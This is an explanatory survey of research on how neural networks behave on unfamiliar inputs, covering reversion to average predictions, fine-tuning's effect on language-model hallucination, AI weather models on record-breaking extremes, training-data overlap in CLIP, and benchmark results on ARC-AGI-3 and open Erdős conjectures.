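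Under the Gaussian loss, a network predicts both a value and a spread around it. Its best guess without information about the input is the average label with a wide spread. The predicted spread grew as inputs became less familiar, which rules out the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs just push all outputs towards zero.

Some unfamiliar inputs did not move predictions toward the constant. Digits altered by an attacker produced larger activations than ordinary digits, and predictions further from it. A network that estimated age from faces reverted to the constant when the pictures were blurred, but predicted higher ages when they contained scattered bright and dark pixels, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong response if it contains a pattern the network has learned to detect.

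Kang and colleagues used reversion to make a system cautious without building a separate detector. The system earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the points for each choice. With ten equally common classes, a random guess is right one time in ten, so it earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. A network that reverts to these averages will predict −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so it will abstain. On four image datasets, the system abstained more often as the shift grew, and it increasingly outscored an ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained. The researchers doubt that it beats the best purpose-built methods. Because it depends on reversion, it also offers little protection against attacks or the noise that looked like wrinkles.

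### Pattern and size

The two findings are easiest to reconcile in a ReLU network without biases, where multiplying the input by ten multiplies every logit by ten. The gap between two logits is therefore the input's size times a response that depends only on its pattern, meaning the relative values of its parts. Kang and colleagues' theory of shrinking activations covers such networks when inputs are limited in size, and it suggests that many unfamiliar patterns get a weak response. Hein and colleagues hold the pattern fixed and increase the size without limit. If an unfamiliar pattern produces a gap of 0.1 between two classes, the confidence is 52%, but at a hundred times the size, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%.

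Sketches, blur and new patients change the pattern but keep pixel values in their usual range, so reversion is more likely. A sensor fault or a blood test recorded in the wrong units can multiply an input by a thousand. In those cases, the theorem of Hein and colleagues is a better guide to the network's output.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings differently. They limit their theorem on unbounded error to networks that predict unrestricted numbers and have no *normalisation layers*, which rescale activations to a standard size. Softmax probabilities cannot grow without bound, as they point out, but they can still approach 100%. Normalisation matters more, because many language models rescale the activations for each input separately, which can cancel the effect of a larger input. Reversion does not depend on normalisation, however, since Kang and colleagues found similar internal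 changes in small image networks with and without it. Rocha and colleagues add that reverting to a constant may be the more dangerous failure, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives a later theoretical result about models that read a table of labelled examples and then predict the label for a new row. It shows that all rows sufficiently far from the table's data get the same prediction, so the model is right on those rows only as often as that one answer is correct. The argument assumes that when a row is very unfamiliar, the model gives all the table's examples nearly equal weight and so takes the same average each time. The constant prediction follows almost immediately from this assumption. It is harder to say when the assumption holds, because the weights depend on products of the model's internal values for the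 row and for each example, and larger values can make the weights less equal.

### What language models fall back on

A large language model first learns from a broad collection of text (*pre-training*) and then from a smaller set of example answers or graded responses (*fine-tuning*). In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuning determines what the model guesses when it lacks the facts to answer a question. Some fine-tuning questions require facts that the model did not learn in pre-training. The model cannot easily learn the correct answer to each of them, but it can lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. It later gives that type of answer to any question beyond its knowledge.

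The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, and measured a question's unfamiliarity by how badly the model did on it before fine-tuning. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, one version of the fine-tuning data spread the answers evenly over A, B, C and D, and the model's predictions on unfamiliar questions approached 25% for each letter. In another version, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, and the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions moved towards that split.

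On trivia questions, a model fine-tuned on correct answers gave wrong answers more often as the questions became less familiar. A second model, fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, said it more often on unfamiliar test questions. A third model was fine-tuned on the same number of "I don't know" replies, spread across familiar and unfamiliar questions, and it said "I don't know" no more often when test questions were unfamiliar.

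Fine-tuning by reward had the same effect. On MMLU, a correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3, so guessing among four options averaged −1.75. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was the better policy, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, the model increasingly abstained. A model's invented answers may therefore reflect fine-tuning that rewarded guessing. The experiments used one small model, but they changed the training examples directly, so they are stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

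### Extra features inside a language model

*At the Edge of Understanding*, a 2026 study that trained a small model on stories without spelling mistakes, examines what changes inside a model before it answers. The study uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that converts the model's activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Its training loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣzᵢ, where x is the activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, zᵢ is the strength of feature i and λ sets the penalty for using features. The autoencoder so learns to describe familiar activations with few features.

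The researchers tested 50 stories at each level of typos, with 50 random arrangements of the errors. The number of different features active in the model's sixth layer rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. When every word contained a typo, the number was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

They interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that the model infers from the typos. But the autoencoder was also trained only on clean stories, and it may need more features simply to approximate activations that are new to it. The number of active features is therefore better evidence that an input is unfamiliar than of how the model interprets it. This is also consistent with the shrinking activations in image networks, because more features can be active even as the activations as a whole get smaller.

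A combined score adds the reconstruction error to the strengths of the active features, with more weight on features that were rare in training. The score averaged 527.9 on clean stories, 568.7 on stories with typos in half the words, 558.0 on modern poetry and 600.4 on Shakespeare, so it responds to style as well as spelling.

Typos also lowered accuracy in larger models. When 5% of the words in MMLU questions had typos, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and GPT-4o mini's from 82.1% to 74.9%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the drop may be a different size in newer ones.

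Part of the drop in scores may come from memorisation, since a typo can disrupt a question that a model has seen before. On a version of MMLU designed to avoid questions the models had already seen, typos in 75% of the words lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 5.8 points, compared with 13.3 on the original. Llama's score fell by 7.4 points on the new version, and its number of active features rose by up to about 10%.

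The researchers also tried to fix the problem by adjusting Llama so that its features on error-filled speech transcripts moved towards the average for clean versions of the same passages. Its score on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, but its score on the clean passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%. The gap narrowed only from 10.5 points to 9.6, so most of the gain was a general improvement at the task.

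## Can a model predict events more extreme than any it was trained on?

Weather forecasting is well suited to testing this because researchers can check a forecast within days, and they can remove the strongest storms from a model's training data to see whether it still forecasts them.

Conventional forecasts come from *numerical weather prediction*, in which a computer divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for its motion, heat and moisture step by step. The equations stay the same when a storm breaks a historical record. An AI weather model uses a neural network instead of these equations. The network takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six or twelve hours later, then repeats this step to forecast many days ahead. It usually learns the step from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts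 (ECMWF) makes by fitting a physics-based model to observations. A trained network can run more than 10,000 times faster than a numerical model. But *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI models still rely on physics-based ones for training data and, generally, for the starting conditions of each forecast.

Climate scientists call an event a *gray swan* if it is physically possible but absent from the historical record. A model has to extrapolate to predict a storm stronger than any in its training data, but if the data includes similar storms from other regions, it only has to transfer a known pattern to a new place. In the hospital example, extrapolation is like diagnosing the five-year-old, and transfer is closer to diagnosing the patient with both a pacemaker and a collapsed lung.

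### Deleting the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They measured the strength of a tropical cyclone (a hurricane or typhoon) by the air pressure at its center, which is lower in stronger storms. From weather data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed about a quarter of the data, including nearly all storms in Categories 3 to 5 of the five-step hurricane scale. As a control, they trained another version on a dataset of the same reduced size that kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times, with different random starting parameters.

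The test set was 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, which corresponds roughly to Category 5. The researchers ran each copy from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 255 forecasts per storm. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in one day. Almost all the forecasts from versions trained on strong storms showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The version trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

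The other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the version trained without strong storms intensified it for about a day, after which the storm almost stopped strengthening at around 988 hPa. If the storm was already stronger than that, this version weakened it towards pressures found in its training data, much as image classifiers drift towards average predictions. A city relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a moderate storm, with no sign that anything was wrong. The usual accuracy scores did not reveal the problem either, because this version did about as well as the others on global weather, storm tracks, and Category 1 and 2 storms.

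The control rules out the smaller dataset as the cause. The researchers also checked whether the network had failed to learn the relevant physics. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the pull of low pressure nearly balances the Coriolis and centrifugal forces. Even the version trained on all the data broke this balance within about 200 km of the center, yet it forecast the storms fairly well. The examples missing from the training data therefore explain the failure better than gaps in the physics the network learned.

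However, the experiment was a hard test because it removed everything between Category 2 and Category 5, whereas a real record-breaking storm might be only slightly stronger than the previous record. FourCastNet is also an old model. The researchers chose it partly because newer ones cost much more to retrain. They expect models that learn in the same way to have the same limit, but they did not test any.

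The earlier study *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) tested a different kind of extrapolation. It altered the conditions of the 2017 storm that threatened California's Oroville Dam to represent other climates, including a future one. In one AI model's forecast, almost the entire effect of the future climate disappeared within 24 hours. The study compared the forecast with a physics-based simulation, which could have errors of its own, because nobody can measure that future storm.

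### Learning from storms elsewhere

The version of FourCastNet trained without strong tropical storms still had many examples of low pressure in its training data, because pressure in storms outside the tropics often falls below 988 hPa. Those examples did not help it predict strong tropical storms. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat that condensing water releases, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs from contrasts between warm and cold air, so wind and pressure follow different patterns in the two kinds of storm.

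Sun and colleagues then removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. This time the model forecast strengthening for every test storm in that basin, and the forecast pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of the model trained on the full data. The North Atlantic test was easier because that basin accounted for only about 9% of the samples removed in the original experiment, compared with about 51% for the Western Pacific. The model tested on Atlantic storms had therefore kept most of its strong examples.

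In 2024, Dubai received roughly twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data, and two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. According to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* attributes this success to similar weather in other regions of the training data and calls this kind of transfer "translocation". The event shows that a record for one place may not be out of distribution for a model trained on the whole planet, though a single event cannot show how often translocation works.

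### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied a large collection of events instead of single ones. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells and found each cell's highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month. In 2020, ERA5 contained 162,751 readings above the heat records (about one temperature reading in 1,100), 32,991 below the cold records and 53,345 above the wind records.

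The researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The AI models were mostly more accurate across all weather, but for record-breaking weather HRES had smaller errors at nearly every forecast length. The gap was widest in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models predicted too few records, and the ones they did predict tended to be too mild.

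The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues liken this to a "soft cap" on predictions at each location. If a model could never exceed the old heat record, its forecast would be at least 5 degrees too low when the temperature beat the record by 5 degrees. A soft cap lets forecasts go somewhat past the record, so the shortfall is smaller but still grows with the margin. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew. It underestimated the largest heat and wind records, but much less than the AI models did.

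Predicting these records can involve transfer between places as well as extrapolation, because a temperature that breaks a record in Siberia may be ordinary in Spain. There are also fewer independent events than records, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring grid cells. The version of GraphCast used for 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, so its training data may have included values as extreme as some of these records. That would have helped GraphCast, but it still did worse than HRES.

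### Does a cautious forecast mean a failure to extrapolate?

Forecast errors that grow as events become more extreme can also have a purely statistical cause. Suppose forecast A of tomorrow's temperature has a correlation of 0.9 with the actual value and varies from day to day as much as real temperatures do. Forecast B contains the same information, but moves each of A's predictions 10% closer to the long-run average, or normal, to minimise mean squared error. If temperatures follow a bell curve, then on days that turn out 10 degrees above normal, A predicts 9 degrees above normal on average and B predicts 8.1. On days 20 degrees above normal, A falls short by an average of 2 degrees and B by 3.8. Over all days, however, B's mean squared error is 5% lower than A's.

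HRES resembles A because it simulates one possible course of the weather, while many AI models resemble B because their training minimises squared error. B would do better on ordinary weather and worse on records, with errors that grow in proportion to the extreme, even though both contain exactly the same information. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from real forecasts. Physics-based models usually look better when researchers select days on which an extreme occurred, and AI models usually look better when the scoring penalises false alarms more than misses, although their forecasts contain similar information.

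Statisticians call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*. A model that predicts a disaster every day will look excellent if researchers check only the days with disasters. Zhang and colleagues were aware of this, so they also counted false alarms, using a range of thresholds for what counted as a predicted record, and HRES still did better. Moving every forecast closer to the average would not by itself explain that result, because a lower threshold can compensate. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used forecasts from the same public archive, recalibrated each model's output before scoring it, and found GraphCast and Fuxi more informative than HRES in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. Whether HRES contains more information about coming records is therefore not settled.

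Newer AI models avoid part of the problem by producing an *ensemble*, a set of different forecasts that represents the range of possible weather. The first large comparisons suggest that these models handle records better than Zhang and colleagues expected. Zhang and colleagues had predicted similar trouble because the models learn from the same historical data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record-breaking heat in every region and at every forecast length examined, and weather station measurements confirmed the result. *Beyond the record* (2026) found the same advantage beyond local records for most variables and forecast lengths.

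These results undermine the claim that AI models generally fail on events that exceed local records. They are consistent with the experiment on deleted cyclones, because the models may have learned from similar weather elsewhere. Retraining one of the new ensemble models without the strongest storms from any region would test extrapolation more directly.

### Good tracks, weak winds

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three ensemble models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. Each model produced about 50 forecasts per storm, and the researchers measured how much probability those forecasts gave to the storm's actual position. Among storms from 2021 to 2023 with enough usable forecasts, GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 68% and FourCastNet 3 beat it on 58%. FGN beat it on about 90% of 41 storms from 2025.

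GenCast and FGN still underestimated the strongest winds, especially early in each forecast. This may be due more to the training data than to extrapolation. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and both models' storm intensities stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's operational data, which contains stronger winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* further supports this explanation by introducing WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that also learned from a database of historical cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size had an average advantage of a day or more over leading operational models.

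GenCast and FGN also kept a realistic relation between wind and pressure in cyclones, where stronger winds go with lower pressure. The rank correlation between the two was −0.84 for GenCast and −0.83 for FGN, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's data. A forecast can therefore underestimate a storm's strength without getting its structure badly wrong.

This evaluation provides little evidence about extrapolation, because it included every storm of Category 1 or above and the training data contained many storms of that kind. The researchers selected only cyclones that had formed, so they could not count false alarms. One result gives some reason for concern about the strongest storms. FourCastNet 3's position scores got steadily worse as the category rose, while those of ECMWF's ensemble were worst for Category 2 storms and improved for stronger ones.

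### Generating a storm like Harvey

Engineers who design flood defenses need plausible examples of severe storms more than they need a forecast for a particular day. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes StormGen, which was built to produce such examples. StormGen takes the first hours of a storm's rainfall and a description of the desired storm, and generates hourly rainfall maps for the rest of the storm. Its training data came from storms in southeast Texas between 2015 and 2024.

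To test StormGen on unseen extremes, the researchers removed from its training data the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They then gave StormGen the start of each removed storm and asked it to generate an extreme storm, without revealing how long or intense the real one had been. For a typical removed storm, 34.4% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. StormGen also generated 64 continuations from a single hour of Harvey's rainfall. Their median 24-hour rainfall over two watersheds north of downtown Houston was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data, and one in ten exceeded about 460 mm.

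StormGen can therefore produce storms outside the range of its training set. But a forecaster has to work out whether a storm will become extreme, and the researchers gave StormGen that information in advance. StormGen also tends to make storms too long and too wet, which makes it easier to reach the range removed from training. Some of the removed storms may have been new combinations of durations and peaks that were each in the training set, which is an easier test than exceeding both. The paper also warrants caution because its test of whether generated storms fill gaps in flood records used altered historical storms in place of StormGen's output.

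Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, simulated extreme storms by altering the starting conditions of a real one. They used gradients from a weather model to find small changes that would send Hurricane Fiona (2022) along a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. Attacks on image classifiers use gradients in a similar way to find small changes to an image. The simulated storm's pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Since the storm never happened, no measurement can show whether the real atmosphere would have behaved that way.

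### Using physics to supply missing extremes

Researchers can work around the lack of observations by running a simulated climate long enough to learn how often rare events occur. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an AI model on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. They compared the AI model's results with 50,000 PlaSim simulations of a summer. The AI model got the frequency of week-long heatwaves wrong, even for those that occur about once a decade.

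The same AI model was useful for choosing which simulations to continue. The researchers ran 400 PlaSim simulations in parallel and paused them at regular intervals. At each pause, the AI model forecast which ones were heading towards a heatwave. The researchers duplicated those, stopped less promising ones and adjusted the probabilities to account for the copying. This gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, often with a speedup of about 100 times. It worked because the AI model only had to rank the simulations, which it could do even when the temperatures it predicted were wrong. The results cover two regions in a simplified climate without warming, so they do not show how often such heatwaves occur in the real world.

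Forecasters can also combine AI and physics-based models in a single forecast. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes a study of the July 2023 floods in North China, in which an AI model supplied the conditions at the edges of a regional physics-based model. This combination gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a conventional global model supplied the edge conditions.

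Sun and colleagues suggest adding extreme events from physics-based simulations to the training data, as do Zhang and colleagues. A simpler option is to give rare storms more weight in the loss function. Sun and colleagues note that this can help a model learn from rare events already in the data but, like importance weighting, cannot make up for missing ones.

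## Do large models handle new tasks, or did their training data already cover them?

A model trained on much of the public web may succeed at a task that seems new because it has generalised, or because its training data contained something very similar. The Dubai forecasts raised the same question, but researchers could search the weather record for similar storms. Outsiders can rarely search a large language model's training data, so researchers have retrained models on data whose contents they know, or written tasks that no model can have seen.

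### Accuracy on the line

Image models that do better on test images similar to their training data usually also do better on images that differ from it. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a strong correlation between the two accuracies on several collections, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. On a graph of one accuracy against the other, the models fall close to a line. The correlation held across architectures, training set sizes and training times. Existing theory about how such differences affect error gave no reason to expect such a precise pattern.

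Models on the line still lose accuracy on unfamiliar images, but the loss is predictable. Suppose models that get 70% of ordinary photographs right get 50% of sketches right, and models that get 80% of photographs right get 62% of sketches. A model that gets 75% of photographs right should then get about 56% of sketches. If it gets 66% instead, its *effective robustness* is 10 points, the amount by which it beats the line. The line is little help in predicting differences between models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy. D'Amour's 50 copies of one network, for example, still differed noticeably on pixelated images.

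The correlation can also weaken or reverse. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some artificial corruptions and for images of tissue samples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data and irrelevant features can together make it negative, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift. For example, a network may fit a mislabelled picture by relying on details irrelevant to the right answer. This reliance may do no harm on ordinary test data but cause errors once a shift changes those details.

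CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, was well above the line. It learned from captioned images collected from the web. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a short description of each category and picks the best match, so it needs no training on the test's categories. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) note in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that an open version of CLIP does better than ImageNet-trained models on sketches and artistic renditions, but worse on ImageNet's ordinary photographs. Earlier research had attributed CLIP's robustness mainly to its training data, but had not established which property of the data was responsible.

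### Were the "shifted" images in the training data?

Sketches are unusual for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs, but they are common on the web. The open version of CLIP was trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a standard test set of drawings. ImageNet's training set contains near duplicates of only 0.04%.

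To measure weaker resemblance, they used a CLIP model to turn each image into a list of numbers and compared the lists, with a maximum similarity of 1. CLIP correctly classified 35% of sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-exact copy in the training data. The similarity may not have caused the higher accuracy, since a clear drawing of a common object may be both easier to recognise and more widely copied.

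Researchers deleted some of CLIP's training images and retrained it. Deleting the images most similar to the test sketches lowered accuracy much more than deleting the same number at random. Deleting the least similar half of about 200 million images had almost no effect on accuracy.

These deletions were too broad to isolate the effect of close matches, so the main experiment was more selective. For each sketch, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web image that resembled the sketch more closely than that image did. This made the web data no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet was. They did the same for other test sets. CLIP's accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so close matches explain only part of its advantage.

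This is good evidence that CLIP generalises beyond near copies, but the remaining data may have contained many drawings that were not especially close to any test sketch. CLIP could have learned from those how drawings relate to objects. It would then be generalising to new drawings, but not to a kind of image absent from training.

### A classifier in new forests

Models trained on large and varied datasets do not always perform well on new ones. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (2026), O'Shea-Wheller and Murray describe a network trained on over three million camera-trap photographs from 18 American studies. It identified animals with about 97% accuracy on data like its training set, but its accuracy was as low as about 36% on other datasets from the same region.

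They argue that no test set can cover every combination of distance, angle, background and nearby species, so a biologist should test a model on photographs from the place where it will work. They suggest that authors link to online tools that let readers do this. Testing on local photographs is sound advice even where accuracies lie on a line, because a biologist needs labelled photographs from a new forest to find where its line lies and predict a model's accuracy there.

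O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also claim that a model trained on pictures of bottles cannot recognise bottles outside the visual distributions in its training data. The CLIP experiment is evidence against a claim this broad. The 36% figure comes from a 2020 study and is the worst result for one network, which was trained on camera-trap images rather than images from across the web. It shows that three million images can be too narrow a sample, but it is weak evidence about models with much broader training.

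### Training a language model on an invented task

Overlap is also a problem in testing language models. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, point out that test material can leak into the pre-training data. To avoid this, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on an artificial task. They tested whether *chain-of-thought* reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before the answer, works on problems unlike those in training.

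The task uses strings of letters and two operations. "Replace" changes each letter to the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. "Move" moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. The model has to apply two operations in a row and write both the intermediate string and the answer.

The model was always right on combinations from its training data. The researchers then trained a model on replace-replace, replace-move and move-replace, and tested it on move-move. It wrote the correct intermediate step every time but the correct answer only 0.01% of the time. Given ABCD, for example, the model should write BCDA and then CDAB. A model that switched to the familiar move-replace combination after the first step would answer OPQN. The results fit the researchers' explanation that the model copies the most similar combination it has seen.

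Another model was trained only on replace-move and tested on move-replace. All of its answers were correct, but all of its intermediate steps were wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model can apply them in the familiar order and still reach the right answer. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence that a model followed the required steps.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to get back to four. Changing the question's format by inserting, deleting or replacing a symbol lowered accuracy too, and insertions lowered it the most.

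The test with three familiar combinations is fairer than the move-move test because its training data showed what each operation does. The model that scored 0% on move-move had trained only on replace-replace, so it had never seen "move", and a person couldn't have known what the symbol meant either. Counting only exact matches also hides partial success. On a measure of how many characters needed changing, where 0 is perfect, the models' full responses scored 0.13 on the new combination and 0.30 when the operation was new.

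Zhao and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and the same trends when they fine-tuned two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. These results address the usual objection that small models reveal little about large ones. But breadth of training may matter more than size. The models trained from scratch were given only letter puzzles, which did little to teach them that operations can be combined freely. A large language model's training data includes instructions that people have combined in countless ways. Fine-tuning such a model on letter puzzles partly tests whether this breadth matters, though narrow fine-tuning may also teach the model to copy the patterns in those puzzles.

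The researchers' theory doesn't settle the question either. Their bound, like that of Ben-David and colleagues, loosens as the training and test distributions grow apart. For problems that could never occur in training, it allows anything from complete success to complete failure.

When the training data included the new combinations at a rate of about 1.5 examples in 10,000, the model quickly learned them. If large models with much broader training behave similarly, developers could remove many apparent failures of reasoning by adding a few examples of each kind of problem.

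### Puzzles that models may have practised

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system learns something new. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. Every task has its own rule, and the official test tasks are private.

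Language models did poorly on these puzzles until late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to make progress. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation credits such models with some ability to adapt, but suspects that training on similar puzzles explains part of the later gains. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve such puzzles, then check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the training data could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that hardly any private test puzzle would be new.

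ARC tasks represent colours as numbers. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code. This strongly suggests that its training data included ARC puzzles. We can't tell from this how many there were, or how well the model would have done without them.

Even a good score on private puzzles may reflect a limited skill. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that every ARC task has a single correct solution, found by looking for the simplest rule that fits. Many problems outside the test, such as the spring problem, lack that structure.

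### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to try actions, notice what changes, work out how to win and then plan a solution. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

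The designers avoided numbers, letters, cultural symbols and resemblance to existing games. They also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games probably had too much in common. Automated tests pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps to make sure that no level after the introductory one could be completed by chance.

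The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, and thinking between actions doesn't affect it. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch in March 2026, scored 0.50% on the unpublished games, according to results ARC Prize revised in April. ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% under conditions designed for OpenAI's models (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

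### Why one model has two scores

The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that shows the model each frame, passes its chosen action to the game and controls how much earlier play the model can see. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long histories into summaries.

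In July, OpenAI had described the problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and removed the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out much of the game again on each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found an even larger gap.

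Astra's score in the adapter hardly depended on how much reasoning it did. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above Astra's best score in the standard harness, where it scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% with low reasoning and 62.7% with maximum reasoning. It may have done better there with no reasoning than with low reasoning because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into notes, which the harness keeps.

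In the standard harness, Astra had to rely on its own notes and scored 62.7%. It often failed to work out the remaining games, or to use what it had learned. Its parameters were the same in both harnesses, so the score does not show that it was incapable of doing so. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard harness may itself be out of distribution for them. A developer who puts a model into an unfamiliar harness could see a similar loss on tasks the model handles well elsewhere.

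The standard score is better for comparing models. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the lower figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase over 7.8%.

In the adapter, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after models learned to finish the games. This result is hard to explain by memorisation, because the model has to discover each unfamiliar game's rules as it plays. But developers had six months to study the public examples and could have trained models on thousands of invented games in the same format. No public evidence shows how much of this OpenAI did. ARC Prize also notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations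 outside a benchmark.

### Problems nobody had solved

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 mathematical conjectures associated with Paul Erdős. All were open in August 2026, so there were no known solutions for a model to memorise. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

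Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, and four other recent models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

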